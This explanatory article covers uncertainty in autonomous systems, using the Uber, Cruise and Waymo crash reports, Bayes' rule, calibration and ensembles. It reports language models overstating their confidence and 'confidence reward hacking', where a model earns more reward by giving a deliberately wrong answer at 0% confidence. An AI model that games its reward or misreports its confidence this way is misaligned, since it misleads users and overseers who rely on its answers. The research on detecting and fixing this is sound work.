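# How autonomous systems predict under uncertainty, misread their circumstances, and compare with human experts

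## How an autonomous system gets from observation to action

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Such a system has no direct access to the facts it acts on, so it has to estimate what is there and what will happen next from the data it has. A car uses camera images and laser reflections, and a diagnostic program uses the pixels of a scan. The estimates are uncertain, and some are wrong. Work on forming and acting on them draws on statistics, decision theory and machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples.

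An autonomous system's work can be divided into four steps: observing, classifying what it has observed, forecasting what will happen, and acting. The test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an unusually well-documented case, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published how its software worked after the car struck and killed a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The software tracked each object, calculated its heading and speed, and classed it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The class helped determine what goal the software assigned to the object. If the software had classed an object in a travel lane as a vehicle, for example, it generally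 assigned it the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The software used the goal and the object's earlier positions to generate several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the software changed the car's motion plan or began to avoid the hazard.

Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so an error in one step can cause errors in later ones. The Uber software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and predicted that it would stay still. If the object was a person walking, the forecast was wrong even though the forecasting code worked as designed.

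In medicine, the same steps are obtaining an image, deciding whether a shadow in it is a tumour, estimating how the tumour would develop, and recommending either a biopsy or waiting. Many diagnostic programs stop after the second step and leave the rest to a doctor.

### State, observation, action and loss

Suppose a car on a city street at night detects something upright near the kerb, forty metres ahead. The *state*, or circumstances, is what is actually there, such as a pedestrian or a bin bag hanging on a post. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, perhaps a blurred shape and a few dozen laser returns. The possible *actions* include braking, slowing a little, steering round and carrying on. The *loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state. Braking hard for a bin bag might have a loss of 1, because it jolts the passenger and risks a bump from behind. Carrying on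 towards a pedestrian might have a loss of 1,000. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) concede in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that it can be hard in practice to know what they should be.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, sets out the same pieces formally, using utility (the negative of loss) as the measure. A state $s$ occurs with probability $P(s)$ and produces an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s)$. The system then picks an action $a$ by a rule, or policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$. Because the policy depends only on $o$, it has to treat a pedestrian and a bin bag alike if they produce the same observation, even if the right actions differ. Simeone also allows the actions to include deferral, which means passing the case to a human or another decision-maker.

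This scheme has no separate symbol for the *outcome*, which is what happens after the system acts. Loss depends only on state and action, so if carrying on past a pedestrian sometimes ends well and sometimes badly, the loss has to be an average over the possible outcomes. For a car, that is a lot to summarize in one number, and driving software usually forecasts outcomes explicitly.

### What is there and what it will do

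An autonomous system can be uncertain about its circumstances, such as whether a shape is a pedestrian, and about outcomes, such as whether a pedestrian will step out. *Overview of Part III*, which introduces the chapters on uncertainty in a planning textbook, calls the two kinds of difficulty "independent in many ways". A system can have overwhelming evidence that a pedestrian is in front of it and almost none about whether she will cross. Some researchers study only whether pedestrians will cross. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, estimate a pedestrian's intention from data on her attention, her position, the situation and her interaction with others.

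Outcomes also depend on what the car does. A pedestrian who sees it slow down may take that as an invitation to cross. An interview from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, and about how others will respond to them, separately from uncertainty about the state of the environment.

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software classified the bus correctly but mispredicted its motion. The car belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors then owned. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the software perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. Then the rear section hid the front one, and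 the bus slowed. The software kept predicting the motion of the whole bus from the anticipated behaviour of the hidden front section, and commanded braking too late. Arguably, the software was also wrong about the present, since it misjudged how fast the hidden section was moving. Uncertainty about the present and uncertainty about the future overlap wherever the state includes motion. But a better classifier would not have prevented the crash, because the software had already "recognized that the bus could bend", according to Cruise's account quoted by Autoblog (2023).

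Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had a comparable failure that December. One of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), attributes the collisions to software that incorrectly predicted how the towed pickup would move. The repetition matters because a forecasting error in shared software affects every car that runs it.

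In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the software classified the woman incorrectly but predicted her position correctly. She was walking across the road, pushing a bicycle. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would be in the car's lane and fully in its way. The prediction was right partly by accident, because the software assigned bicycles the goal of riding along their lane, and she was crossing it. According to the NTSB timeline, it also came too late for the car to steer round her, as the software had planned 0.3 seconds earlier.

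### Bayes' rule and the rare obstacle

An observation is evidence about the state, and Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for combining that evidence with how likely the state was beforehand:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is the prior probability of the state, $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of the observation if the state holds, and $P(o)$ is the overall probability of the observation. The result, $P(s \mid o)$, is the *posterior probability*, which is the probability of the state given the observation.

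Suppose a detector looks at one camera frame at a time, and 1 frame in 1,000 contains an obstacle. The detector catches 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty frames. When it raises an alarm, how likely is the frame to contain an obstacle?

It is tempting to answer 99%. Count it out over 100,000 frames, though. An obstacle is present in 100 of them, and the detector catches 99. The other 99,900 frames are empty, and 1% of those, or 999, set off a false alarm. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real:

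$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

An alarm means an obstacle is present only about 9% of the time. The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of an obstacle ninetyfold, from 0.1%, and silence lowers it to about 1 in 100,000. The 9% figure is low because empty frames outnumber frames with obstacles by 999 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Improving the catch rate would therefore hardly help. Catching every obstacle would raise the figure to 9.1%, while keeping the 99% catch rate and cutting false alarms to 0.1% of empty frames would raise it to about 50%.

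Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of warnings to drivers will be true, even if a system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. They added that experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

If the next frame also sets off the alarm, the 9% becomes the new prior and the posterior rises to about 91%, assuming that the detector's errors in the two frames are independent. They seldom are. A wet patch that resembles an obstacle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, in which case the second alarm adds very little information. A different kind of sensor adds more information to the extent that it fails for different reasons. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous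 Miles* (2026) gives redundancy as one reason for combining cameras, lidar and radar. It also calls the company's detailed street maps a "prior", an additional source of information that is especially helpful in poor visibility. Under Bayes' rule, the prior has more influence on the posterior when fog makes the observation less informative.

This arithmetic depends on correct input figures. One would check the answer by measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

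### How doubt passes down the chain

The classifying step can pass on its whole posterior or just its best guess. If it passes on only the label "pedestrian", later steps cannot recover whether the probability was 51% or 99.9%. Simeone shows that a system that maximises average utility in an environment with known probabilities can choose as well from the posterior alone as from the full observation.

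Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, built a system for road intersections. It keeps one motion model for each thing another car might do (go straight, turn left, turn right) and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as the car moves. It projects each manoeuvre forward as a path with a margin of error, then adds uncertainty about the vehicle's own position and calculates the probability of a collision. In one encounter, the other car was 79% likely to go straight, and the chance of a collision on that path was 42%. The researchers had set the limit at 1%, so the vehicle stayed in the stretch of lane before the other car's path and yielded.

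In simulated trials at a four-way intersection without signals, the system had no collisions. A planner that treated its forecasts as certain collided in 36% of trials, and one that built its risk limits directly into the route calculation collided in 10%. The team also tested the system on small wheeled robots, in conditions quite different from city traffic. At the last step, the software acts only on the most likely manoeuvre, so in the encounter above it ignores the remaining 21% of the probability. This choice is debatable, because ignoring an unlikely but dangerous manoeuvre can understate its risk. Xu and colleagues argue that a weighted average can also understate that risk, and that when the probabilities are close, the position estimate spreads out and makes the vehicle more cautious.

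Some driving systems have no such visible steps. In a pure end-to-end system, a single neural network turns raw pixels into steering commands, and engineers may be unable to read off an intermediate estimate such as "pedestrian, 9%". Xu and colleagues object that nobody can inspect the safety margins of such a system. A Waymo vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, made a related complaint about competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, and has itself moved somewhat toward end-to-end design. It now favours fewer, larger models and describes the older arrangement, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, as unmaintainable at scale.

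The design in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sits between the two. One component fuses the sensor data into objects and learned numerical summaries, another predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Engineers can train the whole system together and still read out the objects. In any architecture, the car has to respond correctly to what is there and to what will happen, so the four steps still usefully describe what can go wrong.

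### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Two systems can report the same probability for different reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however much the system has learned, because the observation does not determine the outcome. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the system's own limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Even the best possible model of a coin toss can only give heads and tails equal probability. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give equal probability to the word *kichwa* meaning "head" or "tail", but could remove the doubt by checking a dictionary (it means "head").

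The probability alone does not show which kind of doubt lies behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half for heads. The difference may not matter if the system must act immediately, as Bayesian statisticians often argue. It matters when the system can wait, collect more data or decline to decide, and a car can usually slow down and look again.

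Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the system measures. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* classes human behaviour as aleatoric, which seems right for a car that records only where people stand. If half the people who stand at a certain spot on the kerb step out, a million more examples would not change that proportion. If the car also records where they are looking, some of the uncertainty may disappear. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither notion is absolute.

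Others see deeper problems with this pair of terms. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have attached several distinct mathematical quantities to each term, and that two concepts are too few for everything people want to measure. They would start from the decision and its loss, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the same vocabulary, describes conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty. If the data have ruled out all but two models, and those two flatly contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is very high when defined as disagreement between models but low when defined as the number of models still in play. The plain definitions are still useful for deciding whether a doubt calls for more training data or a better sensor, but a figure for "epistemic uncertainty" means little until its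 author says how they computed it.

### Three questions about the chain

A car that brakes at a 9% chance of an obstacle relies on that estimate. How accurate are such estimates, and how can they be tested? A system can also misread the situation, as the Uber software did when it classified a woman on foot as a bicycle. What happens after such an error, and could a better estimate of its uncertainty have led the system to a safer action? Human drivers and doctors misread situations too. Even if engineers dealt with most of these failures, how should a machine's lower error rate affect whether it or the human expert decides?

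## How probabilities are estimated and checked

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a network does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one number per class, a score that can be any size, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the scores are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability for class $i$ is

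$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a car's network scores an upright shape by the kerb 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "bin bag". Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Softmax turns any three numbers into values that look like probabilities. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but raises "pedestrian" from 67% to 87%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how the model learned to assign scores during training.

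### Why honest probabilities score best

Engineers train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce a penalty on examples with known answers. A *scoring rule* is a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the actual outcome. It is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. The Brier score, the easiest of them to work through, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0.

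Say that a pedestrian is present with probability $p$ and the classifier states $q$. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if there is a pedestrian and $q^2$ if there isn't, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. No choice of $q$ removes the 0.21, which comes from aleatoric uncertainty.

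Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test, such as the unsquared distance between $q$ and the outcome. If the true probability is 70%, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training would therefore push the stated probability to 100% whenever the true probability is above one half.

Most classifiers train on the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is also proper, but it has no upper limit. Giving the true class a probability of 0.1% produces a score of 6.9, whereas the Brier score for two outcomes never exceeds 1.

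Properness concerns expected penalties, but a network trains on a finite sample. A large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then keep lowering its training penalty just by inflating its scores, as in the doubling above. The resulting probabilities are too high on new cases, because the network gets some of those cases wrong.

### Measuring calibration

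With two possible states, a predictor is calibrated if, for every probability $q$ that it outputs,

$$P(s = 1 \mid \hat p = q) = q$$

With more classes, Simeone asks the same of the whole distribution. Gather every observation for which the network outputs 67%, 24% and 9%, and pedestrians, bicycles and bin bags should make up those shares of the group. Hardly any two observations produce exactly the same three numbers, so a direct check is impractical. The usual shortcut looks only at the probability of the top class, called the *confidence*, and pools similar values into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

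$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here is an invented test of 100 classifications:

| Mean confidence in bin | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 15 = 10$ points, or 0.10. Merging the first two bins lowers it to 8 points, although the classifier hasn't changed. The merged bin has a confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 66%, because the underconfidence in one original bin nearly cancels the overconfidence in the other. Simeone warns that the ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins, and that no choice both averages out the sampling noise and keeps enough detail to show where the errors are. He points to methods without bins, which plot the running total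 of the differences between forecasts and outcomes.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In Simeone's example, a predictor ignores its observation and always outputs the overall frequency of each state. Suppose, as before, that 1 camera frame in 1,000 contains an obstacle, and a program outputs 0.1% for every frame. The program is perfectly calibrated, because all frames fall into one group and obstacles make up 0.1% of that group. But its output is the same whether the road is clear or blocked, so it cannot help detect obstacles.

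The Brier score does reflect the difference. The earlier obstacle detector, whose alarms mean a 9% chance of an obstacle, has an expected score of 0.00091, compared with 0.00100 for the constant program. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate one state from another, and a good score alone doesn't show which of the two produced it.

Calibration still has practical value. Simeone proves that treating a calibrated predictor's output as the true posterior leads to decisions that are as good, on average, as any based on that output alone. The expected utility calculated from its probabilities is also correct on average. For the constant program, this means choosing the single action that works best on average across all frames.

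### Repairing calibration with one number

In 2017, Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the deep image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, although a much smaller network from the 1990s was not. They attributed much of the overconfidence to the score inflation described above. Their fix, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by a single number $T$ before applying softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on examples held back from training.

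With $T = 2$, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. "Pedestrian" falls from 67% to 51% and "bin bag" rises from 9% to 19%. The ranking of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. For one deep network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, the method cut the ECE from about 17% to just over 1%.

Temperature scaling improves calibration a lot for a method with one parameter, but it can't raise some confidences while lowering others. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every classification, including those in the 55% bin of the table above, where confidence needs to be raised. The correction also depends on the held-back examples resembling later cases, and calibration often deteriorates under distribution shift.

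Overconfidence turned out to be less general than it first looked. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that several of the most accurate newer image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use the convolutional design of the 2017 networks. More accurate systems are therefore not necessarily worse calibrated, and each system's calibration has to be measured.

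### What "90% for this patient" can mean

Suppose a calibrated program gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery. Calibration means that nine in ten of the patients given that figure recover. But this patient is also a woman, over 70, a former smoker and a resident of a particular city, and the recovery rate may differ in each of those groups. Which group's rate is her own probability of recovery? Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

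In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is deciding whether to live in Madeira. In the example, living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite decisions.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, answered in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A good doctor does roughly this, and for John Smith it would mean finding figures for consumptive Englishmen. But those figures may not exist, and two classes can overlap without either being narrower than the other. Narrowing a class also makes its statistics less reliable, because each added characteristic leaves fewer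 people to count. The narrowest possible class contains only John Smith, and its frequency is either 0 or 1.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the main alternatives to frequentism either face a version of the reference class problem or avoid it only by giving no guidance. Someone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, for example, may hold any consistent set of them, but if those beliefs must respect the statistics, we have to decide which statistics. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that "90% given these test results" is a complete statement and "90%" on its own is not. This clarifies what the number means, but a doctor still has to decide which facts to condition on.

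The choice of reference group is easy to miss when a test supplies the "true" probabilities itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval, in which a language model estimates how long a person will live and how likely the estimate is to be close. The answers are scored against US life tables, which give death rates by age and sex. For an 80-year-old man with heart failure, the table's figure is a real frequency among men his age, but it doesn't account for his heart failure.

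Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that once a program has given an answer, the answer is already right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1. The remaining uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information. Similarly, a tumour is either present or absent when a patient is scanned.

The most defensible reading of "90% for this patient" is that 90% of the cases with the same output as hers go well. The program's outputs in effect define the reference class, and another calibrated program may define it differently. When the obstacle detector raises an alarm, it gives the frame a 9% chance of containing an obstacle, while the constant program gives the same frame 0.1%. Both programs are calibrated, but we prefer the detector because it uses more of the relevant evidence, which calibration does not measure.

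### Calibration within many groups at once

A program can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for groups within the population. Suppose it gives everyone a 90% chance of recovery, and 100% of the men and 80% of an equal number of women recover. The errors cancel because the overall recovery rate is 90%. In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed the stronger requirement that a predictor be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

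The method starts from an existing predictor and searches for a group, and a level of prediction within it, where the average forecast and the actual frequency differ by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those forecasts to close the gap, then searches again. The process eventually stops, even though one repair can break an earlier one, because each repair lowers the expected Brier score. Moving a constant forecast $v$ to the true frequency $m$, for a fraction $w$ of all cases, lowers the expected score by $w(v-m)^2$. The score cannot fall below zero, so the number of repairs is limited if each involves a minimum share of cases and a minimum gap.

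This goes some way towards answering Venn. Nobody has to pick one reference class if the forecast holds up in all the listed ones. But somebody still has to write the list, and groups that are not on it get no protection. Take 400 patients, with 100 in each of these groups:

| | Over 70 | 70 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 recover | 100 recover |
| Men | 100 recover | 80 recover |

A program that gives everyone 90% is calibrated for women, men, the old and the young, yet it is 10 points too optimistic about women over 70. Adding the four combinations of sex and age to the list of groups reveals the error. But 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce over a million combinations, and most hospitals would have no patients in most of them. Groups defined by something that nobody recorded cannot go on the list. Although multicalibration handles many more classes than a doctor could, it does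 not resolve Reichenbach's conflict between narrow classes and reliable statistics, or give any individual her own "true" probability.

### The stated confidence of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give probabilities in two ways. They use a softmax to assign a probability to each possible next word, and they can also write a percentage alongside an answer when a user asks for one. The same network generates that percentage as part of its text, so it is not guaranteed to match the softmax probabilities or the model's actual accuracy.

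*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text, but much less so after reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. This fits the theory, since the first stage uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, and reinforcement learning usually doesn't use one.

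Later models have tended to overstate their confidence when asked for it as a percentage. In a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest LifeEval questions, where the guess had to be within a year of the age at death, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real probability of being right averaged 9.6%. One simple explanation is that models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

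More recent models look better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner was on a given day. Picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random picking. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or above 80%.

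The team concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence is a very small difference in Brier scores, since the top two models' scores are equal to three decimal places. A Brier score also depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can't show on its own which model was better calibrated. The human comparison is one volunteer, who had a minute per question and scored 0.105.

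Some evidence suggests that calibration errors arise mainly when a model converts its internal estimate into a stated number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, but its stated confidence follows a separate and almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the output to match the internal estimate substantially lowered the calibration error.

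### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' guessing to the way benchmarks are scored. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined use this scoring rule, and developers select and tune their models using such scores.

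Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to print the rule in the question. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions with penalties for wrong answers. Each question included the scoring rule, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

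The team also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. Ordinary grading therefore penalises a useful precaution. The larger claim, that such grading is why overconfidence persists, is plausible but harder to test, because the experiment changed the scoring but not the models' training. The team concedes that real users rarely state a threshold.

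### Training models to state calibrated confidence

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training reward that gives full marks for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and none for an error. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it declined 27.5%, and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. However, these figures imply that its correct answers on PopQA fell from roughly 22 to 18 per hundred questions. A model could also get full marks by expressing uncertainty on every question, although Qwen3-8B still answered many questions in both sets.

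Damani and colleagues instead have the model state a number, and subtract the Brier score from a point for correctness. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the derivation above gives an expected reward of

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier term alone, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score $-0.21$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They prove that the combined reward is safe only if the Brier term has no more weight than the correctness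 term, and show that hacking can occur on practical datasets under unsafe rewards.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while training with their reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics, their reward gave an ECE of 0.10 instead of 0.26, with almost the same accuracy. On six sets of questions unlike those in the first training run, the ECE averaged 0.21 with their reward and 0.46 after ordinary training. That is a large improvement, but the error is still too large for anyone to rely on a stated confidence of 90%.

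ECE can also be low when the probabilities don't distinguish one case from another, as with the program that always outputs 0.1%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The ECE fell, but confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

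Wang and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which the model uses to choose a percentage just as it does any other word. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote a figure below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, and they prove that its effect on any one percentage is proportional to how often the model writes it. If "30%" appears once in a thousand answers, training barely changes how often the model writes it.

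They therefore added an earlier stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, the right ones got a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target still matched the true rate of 40%. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this lowered the calibration error, and confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

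## How a system represents the limits of its own knowledge

A probability of 50% does not show whether the uncertainty behind it is aleatoric or epistemic, so engineers need another way to tell. A common one is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values, and compare the networks' outputs.

Suppose two ensembles, each of ten networks, estimate the probability that an upright shape by the kerb is a pedestrian. In the first, every network outputs 50%. In the second, five networks output 0% and five output 100%. Both ensembles average 50%, so a planner that receives only the average has to treat them alike. But half the networks in the second ensemble are wrong, and more examples would probably show which half.

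Entropy turns this difference into numbers. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

measured in bits. It is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 0 when $p$ is 0% or 100%. If $M$ networks output $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$, the usual decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

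| Outputs of the ten networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five at 20%, five at 80% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Five at 0%, five at 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epistemic term is a *mutual information*. It measures how much, on average, we would learn about which network to believe if we found out the true shape. Finding out would eliminate half the networks in the divided ensemble and none in the unanimous one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalizing the decomposition, and describes it as standard for choosing which examples to label next and for deciding when a system should decline to answer.

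### Bayesian inference over a model's parameters

An ensemble is a cheap substitute for full Bayesian inference, which applies Bayes' rule to the model as well as to the state. The inputs are a family of models with adjustable parameters $\theta$, a prior probability for each setting of the parameters, and a dataset $D$ of observations $o_i$ with their true states $s_i$. The procedure weights each setting by how well it accounts for the data:

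$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i p(s_i \mid o_i, \theta)$$

The output is a probability for each state, averaged over all the settings using these weights. The spread among the settings shows how much uncertainty remains after accounting for the data.

For example, a family might contain just two models, one that gives shapes of a certain kind a 20% chance of being pedestrians and one that gives them 80%. At first the two models are equally probable, so the average is 50% and the epistemic term is 0.28 bits, as in the middle row of the table. Then three such shapes all turn out to be pedestrians. The probability of that is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ under the 80% model and $0.2^3 = 0.008$ under the 20% model, so the 80% model now has a posterior probability of $0.512/0.520$, or 98%. The average rises to 79% and the epistemic term falls to 0.02 bits. The aleatoric term stays at 0.72 bits,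 because the outcome for any single shape is equally uncertain under either model.

A real network has millions of parameters, so nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and engineers approximate it. An ensemble treats a few trained networks as a sample from the posterior. Monte Carlo *dropout* needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of units on each run and treats the outputs of repeated runs as if they came from different networks. This saves a lot of training, but the runs share most of their weights and so probably share many mistakes. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training usually limits ensembles to between five and ten networks, which can miss whole regions of plausible models.

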